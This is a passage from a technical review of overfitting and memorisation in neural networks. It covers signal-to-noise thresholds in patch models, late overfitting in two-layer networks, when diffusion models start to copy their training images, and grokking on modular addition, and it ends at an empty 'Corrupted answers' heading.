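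n·d·SNR⁴ = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d),

which, for σ = 1, is the same ratio as in the XOR results of the previous section.

Examples with flipped labels reduce γ, and in the setting of Xu and colleagues they might eventually dominate the gradient. Kou and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen in the patch setting. An example that falls behind has a larger gᵢ, so its noise coefficient grows faster and catches up, which keeps the gᵢ of any two examples within a constant factor of each other. Since most labels are correct, γ keeps growing. The guarantee of Kou and colleagues can therefore cover any number of steps that is polynomial in the problem's parameters, instead of only √n steps.

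The table compares the two theorems. It omits logarithmic factors and most constants, and ε is again the training loss reached.

| | Cao and colleagues, q = 3 | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | all correct | flipped with probability r, which must be below a small constant |
| Dimension d | at least m⁴n⁴ | at least n² and n‖μ‖²/σ² |
| Examples n and width m | at least a power of log d | each at least the logarithm of the other |
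| Signal strength | no separate condition | ‖μ‖² at least σ² |
| Initialisation scale σ₀ | between n/√d and 1/(m²n), times the smaller of 1/(σ√d) and 1/‖μ‖ | at most the smaller of √n/(σd) and 1/‖μ‖ |
| Step size η | at most the smaller of 1/‖μ‖² and 1/(σ²d) | at most the smaller of n²m/(σ²d^1.5) and n/(σ²d) |
| Benign if | n·SNR³ ≥ 1 | n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d |
| Then | test loss at most 6ε + exp(−n²) | test error at most r + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)) |
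| Harmful if | n·SNR³ ≤ 1 | n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d |
| Then | test loss at least a constant | test error at least r + 0.1 |

With n = 1,000, the cubic activation needs an SNR of about 0.1 in any dimension d, while the ReLU needs only about 0.006 at d = 1,000,000 and less as d grows. If the learned signal grows more slowly than the noise early in training, it stays near its starting size with the cubic activation but keeps growing alongside the noise with the ReLU. In a high dimension, the memorised noise then barely affects the ReLU network's output on new inputs.

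Kou and colleagues ran simulations with n = 20, r = 0.1 and σ = 1, varying the dimension and signal strength. Here are the estimates from above for an easy case and a hard case in that range.

| | ‖μ‖ = 5, d = 100 | ‖μ‖ = 1, d = 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Contribution of the signal, n·SNR² | 5 | 0.018 |
| Interference from memorised noise, √(n/d) | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) | 125 | 0.018 |

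In the first case, the simulated network fitted its training set and reached a test error of 0.1, the best possible with a tenth of the labels flipped. In the second, the interference is about seven times as large as the signal, so the network should do little better than guessing. Neither case satisfies the theorem's conditions, because the first has too small a dimension, since n² is 400, and the second has too weak a signal.

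Similar thresholds appear for other architectures. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) relies on n·SNR² being at least a constant.

### Blocking memorisation

If memorisation keeps the network from learning a weak signal, preventing memorisation should help. Huang, Han and colleagues tested this idea in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (2025), using the same data with correct labels and the activation max(0, z)². When n·SNR² is small, ordinary gradient descent drives the training loss towards zero but leaves a test error of at least 24%.

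Their remedy is to flip each training label with a small probability, drawn anew at every step. Once the network has fitted an example, the correct label produces almost no gradient, but a flipped label produces a large one that pushes ρᵢ back down. The noise coefficients therefore stop growing once they reach a constant size. The flips disturb γ much less because it averages over all the examples, and it keeps growing exponentially. The test error ends up below 2·exp(−Cd/n²), for some constant C, while the training loss stays high.

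Training with random label flips takes longer. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the fine detail of the images. Random flips improved test accuracy, and the gain increased with the amount of noise. This supports the idea that memorisation can crowd out feature learning, although nobody measured the two separately on photographs. Permanently wrong labels would not have this effect, since the network could memorise them.

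### XOR with correlated signals

In the XOR version that Meng and colleagues studied, the signal patch is a + b or its negative for label +1, and a − b or its negative for label −1. The vectors a and b are at right angles. If they have equal lengths, a + b and a − b are also at right angles, as μ₁ and μ₂ were before. If a is longer than b, the angle θ between a + b and a − b is less than 90°, and its cosine is 0.8 when a is three times as long as b.

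Correlated signals interfere during training. Examples containing a − b also push on a filter that is learning a + b, with the push weighted by cos θ. Meng and colleagues proved that the steepness of the loss differs by a factor of at most about 2 between any two examples, so the interference cannot outweigh the push from the a + b examples when cos θ is below 1/2. In this range, the threshold has the same form as in Kou and colleagues' linear problem, which means that XOR is no harder, up to constants, than recognising a single signal.

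Meng and colleagues needed a different proof for larger correlations. It allows 1 − cos θ to be as small as about 1/√n, but has stricter conditions, including a dimension of at least n³m³‖μ‖²/σ². Overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² is at least of order m²σ⁴d, and harmful if ‖μ‖⁴ is at most of order mσ⁴d. With m = 40 and cos θ = 0.8, these bounds on ‖μ‖⁴ differ by a factor of 1,000. Neither bound includes the number of examples, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the larger starting weights in this proof.

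The gap may come from the proof rather than the networks. In simulations with these values and 10% of the labels flipped, the boundary between high and low accuracy was close to a straight line in a plot of n against d/‖μ‖⁴, as we would expect if n‖μ‖⁴/d still set the threshold.

Meng and colleagues also compare their result informally with the d² examples that kernel methods need for XOR hidden among d coordinates. If ‖μ‖ and σ are both about 1, their threshold requires only somewhat more than d examples. However, their theorem also requires d to be at least of order n², which rules this case out, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

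### Why small networks miss patterns

A network that learns only some of the patterns it needs can also fit its training set and fail on new inputs, without memorising anything. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, built a patch problem in which small networks fail this way much more often than large ones.

Their inputs consist of pairs of signs. The label is +1 if at least one pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and −1 otherwise. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response across the pairs. Four filters are enough to represent the rule, one for each kind of pair.

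Suppose every positive training example contains all four kinds of pair and every negative one contains both allowed kinds. A network can then fit the training set by detecting (1, 1) and ignoring (−1, −1), but it will misclassify a new input whose only positive pair is (−1, −1). Brutzkus and Globerson proved that, in at least about 69% of runs, a four-filter network fits the training set perfectly but ends up with a similar gap in what it detects. With at least 240 filters, the network almost always learns the exact rule.

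As Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found for XOR clusters, the cause is that a small network may start with no neuron near one of the patterns. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that in plain XOR on four points, this happens to a four-neuron network with probability at least 3/4, and that training doesn't fix it. A wide network's weight vectors gather around a few directions during training, so the rule it learns is not much more complicated than the small network's.

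The difference can greatly affect how much data is needed. If 98% of the examples in each class contain every allowed kind of pair, the wide network needs only two training examples to get a test error below 0.5% with about 95% confidence. The small network needs at least 129, because its training set has to include the rarer examples that expose its mistake. When at most 70% of the examples contain every allowed kind of pair, the theorem no longer guarantees a gap.

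They found a similar effect on handwritten digits. They trained a network with 120 filters on MNIST, grouped the filters into four clusters, and used the cluster centres as fixed filters in a small network. They then trained the small network's remaining weights. It did nearly as well as the large network, and better than a small network that had learned its own filters. The large network had evidently learned better features, though four filters were enough to capture most of them.

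### A diffusion model on the same data

Whether a network learns mostly signal or mostly noise also depends on its training task. A *diffusion model* learns to predict random noise that has been mixed into an image, and can then generate new images by removing noise step by step. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a model with a classifier on two-patch data, using a separate signal vector for each class and squared activations for both networks.

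In the classifier, gradient descent pulls a filter towards a direction in proportion to how strongly the filter already responds to it, so the response grows exponentially. Early in the diffusion model's training, the pull hardly depends on the current response, so growth is linear. If the signal grows at twice the rate of the noise, linear growth leaves the filter with about twice as much signal as noise, whereas under exponential growth the signal has grown 10,000-fold by the time the noise has grown 100-fold.

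Han and colleagues proved that the classifier learns almost only signal when n·SNR² is above some constant, and almost only noise when it is below a smaller constant. For the diffusion model, they proved that training can stop at a point where the ratio of signal to noise in the filters is of order n·SNR², so the model learns both signal and noise near the threshold.

Their simulations used n = 30 and d = 1,000. The classifier learned mostly noise at n·SNR² = 0.75 and mostly signal at 6.75, while the diffusion model learned a mixture at both values. They saw the same contrast with images of the digits 0 and 1 placed next to a patch of random noise. When they dimmed the digits to a tenth of their brightness, the classifier relied mainly on the noise patch, while the diffusion model reproduced both patches.

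The theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁷m⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ for the size of network Han and colleagues simulated, so the simulations are better evidence for ordinary sizes. Han and colleagues suggest that learning a balanced mixture of signal and noise could make a diffusion model more robust when used for classification. The balance is not necessarily an advantage, though, because part of what the model has learned is the noise of particular training images. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that overfitting harms such models in most practical settings.

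### How artificial the split is

The patch model simplifies real images in several ways, most obviously in their dimension. Kou and colleagues need the patch dimension d to be at least of order n², where n is the number of training images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be 2.5 billion numbers per patch, but a whole CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072.

The assumption about the noise may matter more. In the basic model, the noise patch has the same distribution in every class, so memorising it can never help with a new input. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) argues that this is why the theory predicts harmful overfitting more often than people observe it in practice. Xu and Chen let the noise vary in different directions for different classes, as it seems to do in MNIST, and prove that a network can then classify some atypical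 examples correctly even when the shared signal is weak. Their result requires the noise in a class to resemble other noise from that class sufficiently more than it resembles noise from other classes, after weighting by the number of examples in each.

This fits Feldman's argument that memorising rare examples can improve accuracy. It also blurs the distinction between signal and noise, because a background that varies differently from class to class carries information about the label. By the definitions used so far, a filter that responds to it has partly learned a useful feature. If the backgrounds later change, that feature becomes misleading. Extra training examples for one class can also reduce accuracy on the atypical examples of another.

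Real classes also have more than one signal. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lion photographs, most of which show a male from the front, while a few show unusual poses or colours. In the paper's version of the model, most examples carry a strong signal and a minority carry a weaker one at right angles to it. A network trained on a random sample learns the common signal and largely misses the rare one, so it makes many mistakes on the minority. Choosing additional examples that the network is unsure about corrects this with far fewer labels than random sampling.

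Bu and colleagues defend the basic set-up by pointing out that different features often lie in nearly orthogonal directions inside trained image and language networks. On this reading, the patches represent the inputs to a late layer rather than regions of a photograph. That makes the clean split more plausible, but it assumes that the earlier layers have already separated the features, which is a large part of what a deep network has to learn.

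## Overfitting that arrives late in training

The networks trained on XOR clusters fitted every wrong label in their first step, because the inputs had far more dimensions than there were examples. With many more examples than dimensions, the order can reverse, so that the network learns useful features early and fits the noise much later. The result then depends on when training stops.

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) worked out how much later the overfitting comes. Their network is

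f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation function, every wⱼ keeps a length of 1 and all the output weights aⱼ start at the same value. The inputs consist of d independent Gaussian numbers. The label is a number rather than a class, y = g(u·x) + ε, where u is a hidden direction, g is a fixed curve and ε is random noise with standard deviation τ. Training minimises half the average squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so it has a continuous time t instead of a number of steps.

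The numbers n, d and m are all large, and the ratio n/(md) is fixed. The network has about md weights, so this ratio is roughly the number of examples per weight. In most of the calculations it is 0.3, which gives about three weights per example, enough to fit the noise. At this ratio, a network of width 1,000 has 300 examples per input dimension.

### Features first, noise later

If the output weights start at an ordinary size, such as 1, training goes through three stages.

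| Training time t | Hidden neurons | Output weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | turn towards u | about 1 | falls | falls by the same amount |
| between 1 and m | still aligned with u | grow, but stay far below √m | falls slowly | roughly constant |
| about m and later | turn away from u | about √m | falls to zero | rises to that of a fixed kernel |

In the simplest case, where g has the same shape as the activation function, the neurons align completely with u in the first stage. The test error then approaches τ²/2, the lowest possible value with noisy labels. The neurons lose this alignment in the last stage, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

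The first stage is this short only if g has an overall upward or downward trend, which lets the neurons detect u immediately. XOR has no such trend, so the time needed to learn the signal in Glasgow's analysis grew with log d.

### Why fitting noise takes so long

The network needs large output weights to fit the noise, because a single neuron can match the noise only to a limited extent. If we take the activation to be linear for simplicity, we can measure the match by the average of εᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training set. This average is the dot product of w with the vector (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ, whose length is about τ√(d/n), so a weight vector of length 1 can achieve an average of at most about τ√(d/n).

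The network's output is an average over neurons, each multiplied by its output weight. If these weights all have size a, the average of εᵢf(xᵢ) is at most aτ√(d/n). A network that reproduces the noise exactly has f(xᵢ) = εᵢ, which makes this average τ². So a must be at least

τ√(n/d) = τ√(m · n/(md)),

which grows like √m when n/(md) is fixed. For m = 1,000, n/(md) = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, this comes to about 5. Montanari and Urbani use a theorem that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996, which gives the same result for nonlinear activations up to a constant factor.

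The argument uses essentially the same measure of capacity that gave useless guarantees for the networks of Zhang and colleagues. The measure is informative here because the argument applies it only to networks whose output weights are no larger than those training has produced so far.

The output weights also grow slowly. Each aⱼ changes at a rate of n/(md) times the average product of the remaining error and the neuron's response. If only noise is left, this average is at most of order √(d/n), and therefore of order 1/√m. Weights that must reach √m at a rate of 1/√m take a time of order m.

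This agrees with the growth that Montanari and Urbani calculated for labels of pure noise. When there is also a signal, the neurons already point along u by the time only noise is left, and the output weights at first drift even more slowly, by an amount proportional to t/m. Montanari and Urbani still expect overfitting at times of order m, but their numerical solutions did not cover enough widths to determine the rate.

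The rest of the network adjusts quickly to the current size of the output weights. When Montanari and Urbani plotted training error against a/√m, networks with slowly growing output weights followed nearly the same curve as networks with fixed output weights. At a fixed ratio n/(md), larger networks therefore overfit later.

### What the network unlearns

In the last stage, a neuron's component along u shrinks to about 1/√m while its output weight grows to about √m, so their product stays near 1. As with random features on the XOR clusters, the average response is almost linear in such a small component, and the large output weight makes up for the shallow slope. The network therefore keeps only the linear part of g.

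In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the straight-line part of g has variance 0.9 and the curved part about 0.17, with τ = 0.3. The best possible test error is 0.045, and a network that always outputs zero has an error of 0.58. By their formula, the error after unlearning is between 0.13 and 0.15, which is about three times the best possible error but far below the zero network's.

Unlearning can also happen without overfitting. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) studied a similar network that trains on fresh examples at every step, so it has no training set to memorise. Its neurons can still turn quickly towards u and then slowly away. A strong curved part in the target favours this, while larger initial output weights reduce it. The paper's equations show how this can happen when the activation function curves upwards and g curves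 downwards. Neurons with positive output weights can't reproduce g's downward curve, so the loss is lower when they align only weakly with u and fit a straight line.

### What is proved and what is approximate

Most of Montanari and Urbani's results rest on an approximation. The error on each training example is a random function of the weights, and they replaced it with a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. For this simplified problem, their equations for training are exact as n and d go to infinity. They derived the behaviour of wide networks by solving these equations numerically for increasing m and by calculating corrections of order 1/m. Real two-layer networks trained with stochastic gradient descent agreed closely with the predictions.

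For the original problem they proved two weaker results, neither of which covers unlearning. The first is that the output weights grow at most in proportion to t, and the gap between test and training error is at most of order t²/√m. Serious overfitting therefore can't begin before a time of order m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the approximate theory predicts that overfitting begins at around 10,000. The second result is that the real network follows the equations for the first stage up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3).

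### Starting with large weights

If the output weights already start at a size proportional to √m, the network does little feature learning. Within a time of order 1/m, it fits the best straight-line approximation to g. The hidden weights barely move, as in the fixed-feature regime, and training and test error fall together.

At times of order 1, the hidden weights move a long way, but at right angles to u. The training error falls while the test error stays constant, so this movement only fits noise. If the initial output weights are large enough, the network interpolates at this point. Otherwise, the output weights grow until the network can interpolate, which takes a time of order m, and the test error rises further. In both cases, the network fails to learn the curved part of g.

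### Early stopping

The usual way to avoid late overfitting is *early stopping*, which means measuring the loss on held-out examples during training and keeping the weights that gave the lowest loss. In Montanari and Urbani's setting, the best time to stop is the end of the first stage. Stopping at the best epoch would also have avoided the large drops in accuracy that Baygorrea and Gomes saw on MNIST.

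Early stopping can only keep features that the network has learned, so it does little for a network with very large initial weights. It may also reduce accuracy on data with many rare kinds of example, where Feldman showed that memorising can help. Montanari and Urbani's data contain no such examples, so fitting the noise brings no benefit in their setting.

### When image generators begin to copy

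Marion and Wu (2026) stress in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that interpolation can be benign for a classifier but not for a diffusion model. The function that best removes noise from a finite set of training images always leads back to one of those images, so a model that learned it perfectly would generate only copies.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when diffusion models start copying their training images. They trained the models on 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. The networks were U-Nets, a common convolutional design for diffusion models, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters.

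At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Other thresholds gave the same dependence on n.

The 4-million-parameter network's image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. The network began copying training images only after about 300n steps. With n = 1,024, it produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its images were copies at 1.62 million steps.

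Repetition alone does not explain this delay. Each step used 512 images for all but the smallest training sets, so 300n steps always amounted to about 150,000 passes through the data. To separate the effect of repetition from that of n, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole data set at every step, with n between 128 and 512. After a given number of steps, each model had then seen every one of its images equally often, but copying still began later in proportion to n.

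### Why the delay grows with the number of images

A random-feature model, whose hidden weights stay fixed, shows where the factor n can come from. Its loss is quadratic in the output weights, so the error along each direction in weight space shrinks at a rate proportional to the loss's curvature in that direction.

Bonnaire and colleagues calculated these curvatures for Gaussian data, with many more examples (n) than dimensions (d) and many more hidden neurons than examples. About d directions have a curvature that does not depend on n, and the model learns the general shape of the data along them. About n others have a much smaller curvature, proportional to d/n, and the model memorises along these. The remaining directions affect neither training nor test loss.

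The factor 1/n appears for the same reason as in the patch model, because changing the output near a single example affects only one of the n terms in the average loss, while learning a general pattern affects them all.

Late memorisation therefore does not require feature learning. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) notes that Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart independently found the same delay using a kernel argument.

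A diffusion model may also start to fit its training set before it starts to copy it. According to *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), a model with fixed features starts to interpolate after a time that is polynomial in the size of the problem, but it starts to copy only after a time that grows faster than any polynomial. Between these two times, the training loss is close to zero, but the generated samples match neither the true distribution nor the training images.

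### A stopping window

In the CelebA experiments, good images appeared after about 3,000,000/W steps and copying started after about 9,600n/W steps, where W is the U-Net's base width (32 for the network with 4 million parameters). The table applies these two rules.

| Training images n | Width 32: good images from | Width 32: copying from | Width 64: good images from | Width 64: copying from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
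| 256 | 94,000 | 77,000 | 47,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 94,000 | 307,000 | 47,000 | 154,000 |
| 8,192 | 94,000 | 2,460,000 | 47,000 | 1,230,000 |

With 256 training images, the network starts copying them before it generates good images, so there is no good time to stop training. For either width, a good stopping window exists only above about 310 images. With 1,024 images and width 32, the window runs from roughly 94,000 to 307,000 steps. With 8,192 images, copying starts eight times later than with 1,024, while good images appear just as early.

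The constants in these rules are specific to small greyscale images of faces, modest networks and one step size. Bonnaire and colleagues saw the same pattern on artificial data from two Gaussian clusters, including when they trained with Adam, which reached both points in far fewer steps. They also expect copying to disappear once the training set is too large for the network to memorise.

Marion and Wu confirmed that the delay is proportional to n on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, using a variant of diffusion and networks of up to 201 million parameters. Larger networks began to memorise sooner but produced better images beforehand. The two studies may disagree about the effect of batch size. Marion and Wu found that the number of steps before memorisation was inversely proportional to the batch size, for batches of 16 to 128. If this rule held for full batches, which contain all n images,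 the number of steps would not depend on n, but Bonnaire and colleagues found that it did. The rule may fail for large batches.

It can also be hard to know when to stop training. In Marion and Wu's main run, the measured quality improved, worsened and then improved again, and they could not explain why. They did not see this pattern on ImageNet. The usual quality scores were nearly the same whether the generated images were compared with training or test images, even after the model had begun to copy training images. Test loss is a better warning sign, since in the CelebA experiments it began to rise some time before copies appeared.

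Marion and Wu conclude that large image models rarely copy their training images largely because of early stopping and the delay before memorisation, which is proportional to the data set size n. On their account, training on a large data set ends long before memorisation would begin.

### Which images a model copies

Large image generators reproduce some of their training images, so the average delay can't be the whole explanation. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports experiments on artificial data with hierarchical rules, which suggest that models first learn the rules and later copy common types of training example before rare ones. Chance may account for part of this order, because a model that has learned only the rules is more likely to produce a common example than a rare one by accident.

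Repetition also affects memorisation. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training data. *Flow matching*, which is closely related to diffusion, trains a network to predict the direction from random noise towards an image. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (September 2026), Yin, Wei and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10 in which they kept the repetition of certain target images fixed and changed the other images of the same class.

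| Other images in the target's class | Targets reproduced at least once |
|---|---|
| 25 different images, once each | 86.0% |
| 25 different images, 16 times each | 80.7% |
| 400 different images, once each | 18.0% |

Adding more copies of the same 25 images barely protected the targets from memorisation, but replacing the copies with different images protected them much more. This was partly because the model with 400 different images learned more slowly. After 10,000 steps, when Yin and colleagues took these measurements, only 56.6% of the images it generated matched the requested class. By 20,000 steps, 80.0% did, and the share of targets it reproduced had risen from 18.0% to 30.0%, far below the 78.0% with repeated images. That rise is consistent with memorisation arriving late, although Yin and colleagues did not measure how its starting time depends on n.

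To find the cause, Yin and colleagues trained pairs of models that were identical except that only one of each pair had the targets in its training data. The difference between the two sets of weights shows what the targets changed. They then measured how this difference altered the gradient from the other images. When the other images were varied, the loss curved more sharply along this difference, so these images pulled the weights back more strongly.

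They could also transfer this pull from one training run to another. When a model trained with repeated images received the pull from varied images, the share of its output that copied a target fell from 2.52% to 1.60%. Giving the model trained with varied images the pull from repeated images raised its share from 0.44% to 1.25%. This is good evidence that the pull affects copying, but each exchange closed less than half of the gap between the two models, so other causes must also contribute.

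### When features align too closely with the training set

Early stopping can't correct a feature that went wrong at the beginning of training. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) describe such a case in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, a study of whether stronger feature learning always improves predictions. They varied the output multiplier c and divided the step size by c. A smaller c means stronger feature learning.

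They trained VGG19 and three ResNets, all standard convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until each had fitted more than 99% of its training set. An intermediate c gave the best test accuracy for every network. For one network on CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 53.57% at the usual c = 1 and 59.76% at c = 1/16, but it fell at even smaller values. Stronger feature learning than usual therefore helped, but only up to a point. In further tests with artificial dog pictures, choosing the best c mattered more when the pictures varied in more ways.

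Yeom and colleagues' theory covers a two-layer ReLU network with inputs x = ys + σz, where y is the class label, s is the true signal direction (length 1) and z is Gaussian noise. If the starting weights are small, the neurons first turn towards the average training input of their class, before the loss has fallen much. With few examples, this average differs noticeably from s. For instance, with input dimension d = 400, σ = 0.1 and 25 examples in a class, the noise left in the average has a length of about 0.1 × √(400/25) = 0.4, so the average is about 22° away from s.

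Smaller starting weights prolong this first phase and bring the neurons closer to the average. Yeom and colleagues call the resulting error *over-alignment*. Larger starting weights allow a wider range of final directions, some closer to s and others further away, which increases the risk of ordinary overfitting. The best initialisation scale balances the two errors. With enough data, the average approaches s, and over-alignment is no longer a problem.

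The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. It assumes that any two training inputs point in broadly similar directions if they belong to the same class, and in broadly opposite directions if they don't. This assumption usually holds in the case with 25 examples per class, but the classes are then so far apart that even a neuron 22° off almost never misclassifies a new input. The theory therefore explains how an optimum can arise, but not why it was worth six percentage points on CIFAR-100.

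## Modular addition with correct and corrupted answers

Montanari and Urbani's networks learned useful features early and overfitted late. In modular arithmetic, where researchers first reported grokking, the order is often reversed.

Addition modulo a prime p gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Addition modulo 2 is XOR. All the sums fit in a table with p rows and p columns, and researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it can learn how the numbers are related only from the answers.

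Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the withheld half barely rose until step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000.

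The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. When Power and colleagues trained on 25% to 30% of the table for a related task, combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For this reason, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. Power and colleagues' transformers never learned some rules. On x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised their training set, even when it contained 95% of the table.

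### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs, and it began to generalise after about 10,000 epochs.

The network represents each number a as the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and a full turn returns to the same point on the circle, just as adding p gives the same number modulo p.

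1. The first layer turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The middle layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into sin(w(a + b)) by a similar formula.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct, and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are as follows.

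| Candidate answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With a single frequency, some wrong answers modulo 113 would score within 0.002 of the correct one, so a network needs several frequencies for a clear margin. The trained network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

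To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these five frequencies from the network's outputs, and the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten matching directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the hidden activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. The network therefore depends on these features, and the rest of its output was slightly harmful.

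### The rule forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure when during training the network began to use them. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the outputs. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training set when only those frequencies are removed.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
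|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first period, the network memorises the training examples and does not need the five frequencies. In the second, it gradually comes to rely on them, even for examples it had already memorised, although neither training nor test loss changes. Test accuracy jumps only in the third period, when weight decay removes the memorised parts that had been interfering with the rule.

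The measures can be computed only after training, because they require the frequencies of the finished network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this limitation as typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when test accuracy would jump.

The role of weight decay is also less clear than the three periods suggest. The same review summarises a theory that weight decay gradually favours the rule because the rule achieves low loss with smaller weights than memorisation does. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay.

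### From fixed features to feature learning

Many researchers explain the delay as a shift from the fixed-feature regime to feature learning. A network's random starting features treat all numbers alike, so two pairs have similar features only if they share a number. Suppose 5 + 4 is missing from the table modulo 7. The most similar training pairs are in the same row or column, but none of them has the correct answer, 2, because each answer appears only once in every row and column. A method that copies answers from similar pairs can fit the training set, but those pairs don't help it find the missing sum.

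*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that models with random features do not grok on these tasks. It suggests that once the training loss is low enough, a network can reduce it further only by learning the right features.

The account is plausible, but nobody has proved it in full. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) reviews the attempts. One proof shows a sharp change of regime but not that the final network generalises. Another, in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), concerns modular addition itself but does not show that gradient descent reaches the small weights that would generalise. Even the theorem on XOR clusters guarantees poor test accuracy after the first step but not after later steps, so it does not prove a long delay.

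In *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) proved a related result for deep networks without activation functions. Under their assumptions, the time to reach a training loss of ε grows only with log(1/ε), while the learned map takes much longer to become simple. Their argument applies to a ReLU network only while each neuron stays active on the same training examples, and they do not prove that this happens.

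### A sudden change without time

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied the change to feature learning without following training over time. They added random noise to every training step and trained until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. This final distribution is the Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior over the weights. The network's features in this distribution depend on settings such as its width and the noise level σ².

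For modular addition with a squared activation function, the problem reduces to a curve for each frequency. Let Φ be the squared size of a neuron's component at that frequency, and δ the fraction of the target function that the network has not yet learned. When both inputs have components of equal size, the negative log-probability of Φ is proportional to

Φ − uδ²Φ² + γΦ³/3.

Here u is proportional to p²/(mσ⁴), where m is the width, and γ is a small extra penalty on large weights. For small Φ the first term dominates, so a small component at the frequency makes the weights less probable. A large component can make them more probable through the second term. As the noise falls, u grows, and a second minimum appears well away from zero and eventually becomes as low as the minimum at zero. Neurons therefore switch from having no useful feature to having a strong one, with almost nothing in between,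 which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

The neurons need not all specialise at once. After some have specialised, δ is smaller, and the others gain less from specialising. With p = 401 and m = 1,000, Rubin and colleagues calculated that specialised and unspecialised neurons coexist for σ² between about 0.227 and 0.175. Over that range, δ falls from 1 to about 0.7.

These results are exact only as the width and p grow to infinity together, with the other settings scaled to match. The calculation uses the complete addition table, so it predicts a critical noise level but can't predict what fraction of the table a network needs or describe a gap between training and test accuracy.

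Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks on a different target, a cubic curve along one hidden direction, and found good agreement with the theory. These networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas fixed features would need about 500,000.

### Corrupted answers

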